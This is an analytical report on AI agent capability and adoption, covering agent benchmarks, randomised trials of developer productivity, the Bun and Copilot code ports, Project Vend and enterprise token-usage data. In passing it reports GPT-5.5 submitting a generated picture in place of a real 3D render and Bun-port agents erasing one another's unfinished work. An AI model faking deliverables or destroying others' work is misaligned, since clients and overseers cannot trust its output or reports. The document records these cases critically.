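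It is harder to tell what the number of agents contributed. In Anthropic's tests on ProgramBench, five copies of Fable 5.1 working as a team reached 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, but used more tokens. A lead agent that could create its own subagents finished with the highest score. On that evidence, extra agents mainly save time. But for a problem that would take one agent a century, saving time may determine whether it gets solved.

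Models that customers can use have also produced new mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. The Astra result is better evidence of unused capability in available products than the Navier–Stokes proof, although Astra was new when OpenAI announced it.

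### Older models in the same harness

Someone could separate the model's contribution from the harness's by giving an older model the same 10,000 agents, 88 hours and proof checker. That would be expensive, and a failure would not show how close the older model had come. Smaller experiments with a fixed harness give some idea of what to expect.

Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 computing tasks from scientific research, graded by hidden tests. Anthropic ran three of its models on them in Claude Code, with the same tools and thinking setting. Fable 5 scored 24.7%, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. The standard errors were around four points, so Fable 5.1's lead is far too large to be noise.

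The research loop gives weaker models a better chance to catch up. When Li and colleagues ran seven models in Claude Code, the gap between the highest and lowest average score was 0.237. Counting only each model's best of three attempts on each task cut the gap to 0.122. The lowest of these best-of-three scores was 0.668, about the same as GPT-5.5's average for a single attempt. A company with a cheap model and a reliable verifier can therefore match a better model on some work by trying several times. However, all these tasks had working solutions from the start, so the results provide little evidence about problems where weaker models make no progress at all.

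### Scientific work without a verifier

In most scientific work, no program can check whether the agent's conclusion is right. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts built the tasks from published experiments and private research projects, and only 15% of the 647 candidates passed the quality checks. The agents could run code but had no internet access.

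In one task, the agent has to explain why some ruthenium oxide catalysts last longer than others. It receives 26 worksheets of measurements, 72 curves and two atomic structures, and must choose among five explanations, such as metal dissolving from the catalyst or changes at its surface. Code can calculate how quickly the metal dissolved, but it cannot settle whether dissolution explains the whole pattern better than the alternatives.

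The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, averaged 57.4 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 57.3. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the grading, using rubrics written by experts. Zhang and colleagues removed the models' names from the material it graded, but it may still have given higher scores to writing like its own, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the two agents are equally good.

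Four other models ran in both harnesses.

| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Better harness, and its lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | Codex, by 15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | Codex, by 5.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | Claude Code, by 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | Claude Code, by 14.1 |

The four differences cancel out almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues ran few repetitions and could not rule out chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the larger gaps, because GLM and Kimi did better in Claude Code in biology, in physics, and in chemistry and materials, while Gemini did better in Codex in all three. None of the four models was running in its own developer's harness, and unfamiliar tool conventions may account for much of the difference, as they did when Xu and colleagues put a small Qwen model in Codex.

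Switching to a newer model helped more consistently. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 8 to 12 points in every field when both ran in Claude Code at the same thinking setting.

Without a verifier, the agents missed important mistakes that command-line checks could not detect. Many knew the relevant science but applied a method that did not suit the data. When they checked their work, they often checked whether the code ran, whether the files existed and whether the format was right. They seldom checked whether the result fitted the rest of the evidence, so they carried on with an analysis that had gone wrong several steps earlier.

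Extra attempts help much less here. Ten thousand agents would produce many plausible accounts of the catalyst, and someone would have to choose among them. A second model can judge them, but far less reliably than Lean checks a proof. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a test of deep research reports, changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of systems stays the same. Such a judge can compare products, but when correct answers are rare, even a small rate of false approvals would leave most of the accepted reports wrong.

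Training widens the difference between fields. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score each attempt, so models get the most practice on the kinds of problem where a harness can also check their answers. The mathematics results benefit from both the practice and the checking, and both are harder to provide for a question about a catalyst. The closest thing to a verifier for that question is another experiment, which may take weeks and still leave two of the five explanations possible.

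## Coding assistants in trials and in real projects

Software is harder to check than a proof but easier than an answer to a question about a catalyst. Tests can check much of what a program does, but not whether anyone needs it or whether the next programmer can maintain it. People have also integrated models more fully into programming than into any other job, with agents that read a whole project, run its tests and submit changes for review. If close integration brings large gains in any job, they should appear in programming first.

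### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that tested whether AI saves programmers time. The 16 participants developed open-source software, whose code is public, and had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and the researchers chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

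This result is out of date as a measurement of coding tools, since the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It still matters for judging self-reports, because the developers misjudged the effect on their speed by nearly 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a late 2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers put their own productivity gain at 50%. They had better tools and may well have been faster, but their estimates can't establish how much faster.

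A year before METR's trial, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task in a lab study (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The setting is a more likely reason for the better result than the tools, since Google's tools were older than METR's. METR's developers worked on code they already knew well, where a model's suggestions save less searching and reading.

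METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had already moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 96 | −21% | Wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
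| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so that trial alone doesn't show that AI saved time. The change between the trials, from +19% to −18%, is better evidence. By a rough calculation from the intervals, chance would produce a change that large about once in 40 times. But the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original 16. Models, tools and the developers' practice had also changed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

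METR considers its new estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because of who took part and what they submitted. More developers now refuse to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

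Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.8 hours with AI, plus one of those 20-hour tasks. AI cuts the total for all ten from 56 hours to about 36, a saving of 35%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

Further problems arose after the random assignment. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and could not say how long each task had taken. Some produced more tests and documentation in one condition than in the other.

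Counting hours saved can also overstate the benefit. Some developers told METR that they chose different tasks now that they had agents, and a task that an agent makes ten times faster may not have been worth doing before.

O'Reilly concludes that controlled measurement has become nearly impossible. METR is less pessimistic and suggests running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It also considers assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but expects even more people would refuse to take part.

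### Eleven days to port Bun

A trial on ordinary tasks cannot measure projects that nobody would start without agents. The best-documented example is the translation of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of those mistakes.

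Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. Bun would therefore never have attempted it by hand. With Claude, the work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide.
2. Agents tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files.
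3. They translated the rest in about two days. Two further agents reviewed each change before it went in.
4. None of the code worked yet. The agents fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.
5. They then kept repairing the program until it passed every test on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

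Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for problems and had Claude change the workflow that had caused them.

The tests numbered more than 60,000 on one system, and Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value in the code, which lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. Other faults came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Rust leaves one kind of check out of the finished program, and one of those checks contained a necessary step.

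The new code was merged into the main project after eleven days, but Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that Bun had not published a numbered release containing it by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. Open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) from Bun's AI account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The agents may have been finding many faults, or they may just have been proposing changes faster than people could review them. Lockwood also notes that the $165,000 seems to leave out the cost of the servers that ran the tests.

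Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had a reason to want the project to look good. But Claude Code runs on Bun, as Sumner notes, so a bad port could also have harmed one of Anthropic's products.

### GitHub's 800,000 lines

GitHub rewrote the harness behind its Copilot agent more slowly. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that coding agents translated the harness from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. The agents replaced one component at a time, through 128 pull requests, while developers kept adding features. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports 135 releases during the work.

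In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) describes how Stephen Toub, the engineer in charge, divided the work. For the part that coordinates sessions, Toub used 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code. GitHub's existing end-to-end tests, which try out the whole program as a user would, ran against the replacements throughout.

The port used about $120,000 in tokens and took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. He estimates that before agents existed, a whole team would have needed a year or two. GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer with a team of agents, but Jovanović points out that colleagues built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the changes, though nobody read all 800,000 lines.

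The port is better evidence of an adoption gap than Sumner's work on Bun, because Toub used Copilot, which other companies can buy, while Sumner had a model that was not yet on sale. A customer with an equally good set of tests could try something similar, though few customers know Copilot as well as its makers do.

Other companies besides GitHub have reported rewrites. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a move from Python to Rust at Microsoft while the product was running, and Engineer's Codex reports that six engineers at Shopify rebuilt a shopping app in 12 weeks. These accounts show that such projects are possible and roughly what resources they require. They don't show how often rewrites fail, since companies have little reason to publish long articles about rewrites they abandoned. The estimates of time saved also come from the engineers who ran the projects,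 but an error of 40 percentage points, like the one METR's developers made, would hardly matter when the savings are this large.

### The old program as a check

Software engineers used to regard a complete rewrite as one of the worst decisions a company could make, because it took years and the customer got nothing new. Engineer's Codex argues that agents have changed this because the old program already specifies what the new one should do, and tests can check whether it does it. Bun's tests were especially useful because they were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language of the program they were testing, so they worked on the Rust version too.

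The work is also easy to divide, because an agent can translate one file without waiting for most of the others, and a failed attempt wastes only tokens. A reliable check and many inexpensive attempts also helped agents to prove theorems. In translation, though, the check covers only what someone thought to test. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour, and Bun's filename limit is an example.

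This affects which other projects the results apply to. Microsoft has advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Arie van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun exceeded Microsoft's target speed, at about 49,000 lines a day. But a bank's old payment system may have few tests, and the people who understood it may have retired. Agents could translate it just as quickly and break a rule that nobody had written down. Van Deursen's warning seems right for such systems, which are also the ones their owners most want to replace.

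Agents can also build new software, where there is no old version to translate. OpenAI describes an internal product that three engineers built with Codex in five months, starting from an empty project. It grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Each engineer produced lines of code at about a twentieth of the rate of the Bun port. The engineers began with GPT-5, a much older model than the one Sumner used, which probably explains part of the difference. People also had to decide what the product should do, and more agents would not have made those decisions faster.

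### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Anthropic also publishes figures on its own use of Claude. When it launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote less than 10% of the code in the company's own products. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) takes later figures from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic did not specify what counts as a contribution.

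The two figures are hard to reconcile. If people still wrote 10% of 45 times the old volume, each engineer would write 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024. Either the human share is nearer 2%, or the count includes a lot of code that nobody wrote line by line, such as files that other programs generate.

The volume of code is a poor measure of output. The Bun port added about a million lines to a project that Anthropic owns, but the program was meant to behave as it had before. Bun's users benefit from fewer crashes, but that benefit has little to do with the number of lines.

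The share of code that a model writes also does not measure the work of directing the model. In the Bun port, Claude wrote the code, but Sumner decided how the agents should do the work.

The share of work a model directs may be more informative than the share of code it writes. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure covers more than programming, so it is not directly comparable with the 90% share of code, but the gap suggests that people still supply most of the direction.

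Anthropic is also an unusual company. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of all changes saved to GitHub at about 4%. Other agents would add to that, but the total was probably still far below the share at Anthropic.

### Better models or better practice

Almost all of these records combine the effects of better models and better tools. Claude's share of Anthropic's code grew while the company was releasing new models and improving Claude Code. The Bun port used both a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature that runs many agents in a loop. Sumner says the port would have required a custom harness without that feature.

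The Bun figures suggest that the harness supplied most of the speed. If all 64 copies of Claude had worked for the full 11 days, one copy would have needed up to 704 days, which is longer than Sumner estimated for three engineers. But 64 copies of a model that could not translate a file would only have produced more bad code. Sumner started the project to find out whether the new model could do the translation, and did not expect it to work.

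Two changes in how the agents worked also made the same model more useful in this project. When Sumner first set agents to work on all 1,448 files, they shared one copy of the project, and within about two minutes some were running commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. After Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, the agents stopped interfering with each other's work. Splitting the agents across four copies of the project then made the work faster.

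The second change was the review. The reviewers were also Claude, but each started with a fresh context containing only the proposed change and an instruction to assume it was wrong. One of them noticed that some code would release the same memory twice. The code had compiled and looked plausible, and the copy of Claude that wrote it had missed the fault. The same model found the error once the harness presented the code differently. Sumner gives several such cases but no comparison with an unreviewed port, so it is unknown how many faults the review prevented.

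More tools do not always help. When GitHub gave Copilot's code reviewer better tools for exploring a project, its reviews at first got worse. GitHub's engineers then reorganised the agent's work around the evidence in each pull request, which made reviews cheaper. If the model stayed the same throughout, the tools were useful only once the agent's way of working suited them.

On single repair tasks, switching between competent harnesses made little difference to success rates. The Bun port suggests that the harness matters more when a job is too big for one agent, because someone has to divide the work, keep the agents apart and check the results. Those parts of the job also depend most on the engineer in charge, and Sumner had written the original Bun.

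A trial could measure the separate contributions of the model and the harness by giving developers an agent for every task and randomly varying only the model or the harness. This could also avoid much of the trouble METR ran into. Developers would have much less reason to refuse to take part, or to withhold their 20-hour tasks, if no task required them to work without AI.

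## Tests on whole jobs and paid projects

Programming suits agents because the work is already in files and tests can check much of it. To evaluate agents in other occupations, researchers give them a worker's instructions and files and have people judge the work they produce. Results on the two best-known tests differ widely. In early 2026, the best model matched or beat a human expert 74% of the time on GDPval, which consists of single office tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, and in July the best agent did acceptable work on 15.8% of them.

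### Single tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price sheet and find the international standards that the quote must meet. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

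Another expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked the human's work and the AI's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a model could win some comparisons because of a grader's taste.

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the expert's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

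Later scores on the 220 public tasks look higher still, but they may overstate how well models handle new work. The data company Mercor ran five models on the public tasks and on an extended set of its own. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's, and Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five (78.6%) and the highest on Mercor's set (65.3%). The gap may be because developers trained their models on the public tasks or close imitations, or because Mercor's tasks are harder. The leaderboard includes no explanation of how the work was graded, so these figures may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

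The newest models have been ranked only against one another. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works in the same harness, and judges compare the results in pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1,866, but its lead over Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is too small to separate them. Opus 5, released two months before Opus 5.5, has a rating of 1,730. By the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer the newer model's work about 69% of the time, and this gain comes from the model because the harness is the same.

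### Telling the model to look at its slides

Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-5 without retraining it. Many of its losses came from obvious formatting faults. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious layout errors. In a long general prompt, they told the agent to convert every page to an image, look at it and fix what was wrong. They also let the agent fetch files from the web, and had a second copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

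With the new prompt, the share of agents that looked at their own work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and serious PowerPoint errors fell to 64%. Patwardhan and colleagues credit the prompt with a gain of 5 percentage points in how often experts preferred GPT-5's work.

This is a clear elicitation gap, since GPT-5 could already read images but usually didn't. The gain is small compared with the improvement from newer models. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% within a few months, though some of that rise may come from training the newer model to make the same checks.

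In a separate experiment, GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to format the result. This was mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed. Most managers don't write instructions as complete as GDPval's, so the headline scores probably overstate how well models would do on a typical request.

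A model with a good score also saves less time than the score suggests. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than an expert, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review the result, compared with 404 minutes to do the work from scratch. If the expert redoes every task on which the model loses, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Even if every piece of work passed, the process would be at most about 3.6 times as fast with the same review time. Better models would remove that limit only if experts trusted them enough to check their work less.

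### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used work that someone had already paid for. They bought past projects from freelancers on the job site Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240. These include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio production and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

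An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In the first round, published in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest scores. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

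| Agent | Set-up | Projects accepted, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Its developer's own product | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with additions | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with additions | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with additions | 38 | 15.8% |

(Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives a slightly higher top rate for July 2026, 16.1%.)

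The harness improved along with the models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software the work requires. The newer ones have up to 24 hours, a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a tool for clicking and typing in them. A second agent acts as a demanding client, inspecting the work and sending it back until it approves the result or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

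Nobody ran the same model in both the old and new set-ups, so the harness's share of the gain is unknown. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software, but still scored only about 4%. The step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 changed both the model and the harness and brought 10 more successful projects. The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 kept the harness and brought 18 more, a difference that chance would produce about once in 90 times. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but mostly because its tokens cost more. Better models therefore probably account for most of the rise, though Fable 5 might have done much worse with a one-hour limit and no 3D software.

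The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match people's verdicts on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of it. A judge has to open the model file in 3D software to notice the swap. The critic in the harness also needs to be able to inspect work this way, so it probably misses some of the same faults.

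### Why one score is five times the other

Length may not explain the difference in results, even though the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took four times as long as GDPval's tasks. GPT-5 and competing models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that had taken people hours, and failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

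APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham compare with the other two, is also evidence against task length as the explanation for low scores. Its tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take about two hours, but the top score in February was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The task folders contain duplicates, half-finished work and files from unrelated projects, so the agent has to find the relevant ones. That probably explains part of the low score, but Mercor's experts also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

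Both tests supply all the necessary information, so clearer instructions do not explain the gap between GDPval and the freelance projects. The tests differ much more in the kind of work they contain. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index selected projects that graders could judge by looking or listening, so it leans towards design, video and 3D modelling, where models are weaker.

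The standards also differ. GDPval's expert graders pick the better of two pieces of work, so a flawed report can win if the human's is worse. But a client expects every part of a project to be usable. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. In the first round, 35.7% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupt files or similar technical faults.

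Both tests leave out much of a normal working week, since the agent never asks the client a question, deals with a colleague or receives comments on a draft. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* is closer to office work, with 91 tasks spread over four simulated projects that last several weeks and contain thousands of files. But the agent starts each task without its own earlier submissions, so it never has to deal with its earlier mistakes.

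### Agents left to run a business

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and had to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. Its instructions were to buy products from wholesalers and sell them at a profit. It could keep notes, search the web and message customers on Slack, the office messaging service. The Decoder reports that Claudius lost money, became confused about its identity and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

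Anthropic had blamed many of these mistakes on poor prompts and tools. In the second phase, it gave Claudius software for keeping customer records, switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

The result fits Anthropic's diagnosis, but it would also be expected if the old model had been too weak. Anthropic kept changing the set-up and says there was no clean break between the phases. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would have been a better test. According to The Decoder, even after both changes customers could still manipulate Claudius, it made legal errors, and without strict rules it was too friendly to run a business well.

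Vending-Bench, a simulation by Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, gives each model the same vending-machine business and the same tools. In the original tests in early 2025, even the best models had runs that collapsed. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long, irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the time the context window filled up, which suggests that a larger memory would not have prevented them. The models were from about the same generation as the first Claudius, so their failures are evidence that the first shop's troubles were not all due to its tools.

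AI Village is harder to learn from because it had no controlled comparison. The LessWrong commenters disagreed about what caused its agents' lapses, and the experiment cannot show which of them was right.

### Sorting the failures by cause

Some of these failures have a fairly clear cause, because someone changed one thing and checked whether the failure went away. For others, the table gives only the more likely explanation.

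| Failure | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black squares in PDFs | Poor harness | A prompt to check the pages removed them |
| Badly laid-out slides | Harness and model | The same prompt cut serious errors only from 86% to 64% |
| Wrong or missing material after a short request | Missing context | The same model did better with full instructions |
| Videos of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Mostly harness | The first agents relied on a separate video generator and had little time |
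| A house that changes from one view to the next | Harness and model | Image generators draw each view separately, but an agent could render all of them from one 3D model |
| Amateurish design | Model | It persists with professional software and 24 hours |
| A faked 3D render | Model | GPT-5.5 had the software to make a real one |
| Selling stock at a loss | Harness and model | Software could enforce a minimum price, but customers could still manipulate newer models |
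| Forgotten orders and endless loops | Model | They were not linked to a full context window |
| Legal errors in the shop | Unclear | Claudius may have lacked the rules or failed to apply them |

A harness can sometimes make up for a weakness in the model. A competent designer looks at the slides before sending them, without being told to. If a model doesn't, someone could fix the problem today by changing the harness, without retraining the model, so the failure is relevant to the claim about unused capability.

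By that standard, a better harness would improve results on the freelance projects less than the list of faults suggests. Poor quality was the most common problem in the first round, affecting 45.6% of submissions, and it is also the hardest to fix without changing the model. The fault categories overlap, so even if an agent had stopped producing corrupt files, it would often have delivered a complete project that the client still rejected.

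Newer models may already exceed these limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 67.5% for Fable 5. On AutomationBench, which tests work across several business applications, it scored 41.4%, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5. The July results for the Remote Labor Index came too early to include GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents now available would probably score higher than 15.8%.

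## How deeply workers and firms use the models they have

Benchmark designers choose an agent's tasks and prepare its files, but customers have to find their own uses for the same models, and some ask for far more than others. OpenAI based its January 2026 overhang report on records of these requests. It counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working on a problem before answering. Harder questions usually take more of them, so the count roughly indicates how demanding someone's requests are.

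Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, the user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost 3 times as many per message. Heavy users therefore seem to send about two and a half times as many messages and give the model harder tasks. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber, even without counting Codex.

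### What the sevenfold gap measures

OpenAI concedes that the count is an imperfect proxy for the adoption gap. One weakness is that it compares subscribers with one another, not with the best use each could make of the product. A tax adviser with a hard question every day would use ChatGPT far more than a florist with two a year, even if both used it as well as anyone could.

Another problem with the figure for OpenAI's staff is that it compares an average with a median, and a few very heavy users raise an average but not a median. Subscribers at the 95th percentile use seven times as much as the median subscriber. If use among subscribers follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that fits many kinds of consumption, their average is about twice their median. If use varies as much among OpenAI's employees, the typical employee consumes 7 or 8 times as much as the typical subscriber.

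Tokens are also an input to work, like electricity or hours of labour, so using more of them doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. Later releases of Qwen Code, for example, used more tokens but solved no more tasks. If use is measured in tokens, a subscriber who phrases a hard question badly and has to ask it four times will look like a deeper user than one who gets the answer at once.

In *AI for self empowerment*, OpenAI nevertheless wrote that power users "can produce more economically valuable work". Neither document measures output. The nearest evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would probably both use more features and save more time, so someone in a less suitable job might gain nothing by copying their habits.

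OpenAI has a commercial interest in this interpretation, and much of the overhang report advertises OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. Osborne (2026), who runs the programme, used the sevenfold figure to promote it in *How countries can end the capability overhang*.

Features that people have never tried are better evidence of an adoption gap. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Their employers were already paying for the product. Some of these people may not have needed the features or may have preferred other tools, but this is unlikely to be true of all of them.

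### Leading and typical firms

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August, makes a similar comparison of firms. It ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10%, which it calls frontier firms, with typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In June, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

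Firms in the top tenth always lead on the measure used to rank them, so only the size and growth of the gap are informative. OpenAI redraws the ranking every month, so the figures don't show that the same firms are pulling ahead. The measure also covers only active users, so a company with 20 programmers who use the product heavily could rank near the top even if a thousand of their colleagues never opened it.

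Much of the growth probably comes from the move to agents. An agent that edits files and runs commands generates far more text than a chatbot giving a single answer. By June, Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, an earlier edition, put the gap at 3.5 times and attributed only 36% of it to message volume.

Frontier firms also connect the model to their own systems more often than typical firms do. Plugins give an agent access to company data and procedures. In a given week, 21% of active users at frontier firms use them, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI.

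In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) followed firms that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025. The firms' combined token output roughly quadrupled by March 2026. This growth is consistent with customers slowly closing an initial adoption gap, although the models also improved during those months. Among US public companies, the buyers were larger than other firms and spent more on research.

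OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) takes this as a sign that access alone may not be enough, and advises firms to also invest in training, data and shared ways of working. The comparison only weakly supports that advice, because large firms with research budgets can more easily afford both the product and the training. All the study's researchers work for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

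### Hours saved and profits

Surveys also reach people who use other companies' products or none. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults in a nationally representative US survey from May used generative AI for work, but that this use accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. The time saved equaled 2.2% of all working hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they spend about 14% of their working time with AI and save about 5%, or two hours in a 40-hour week.

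*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup polling from the third quarter of 2026, when 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% used it daily. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration. Tech.co's *Study* summarises another Gallup poll, in which 65% of workers said AI had improved their productivity but only 12% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done at their firm.

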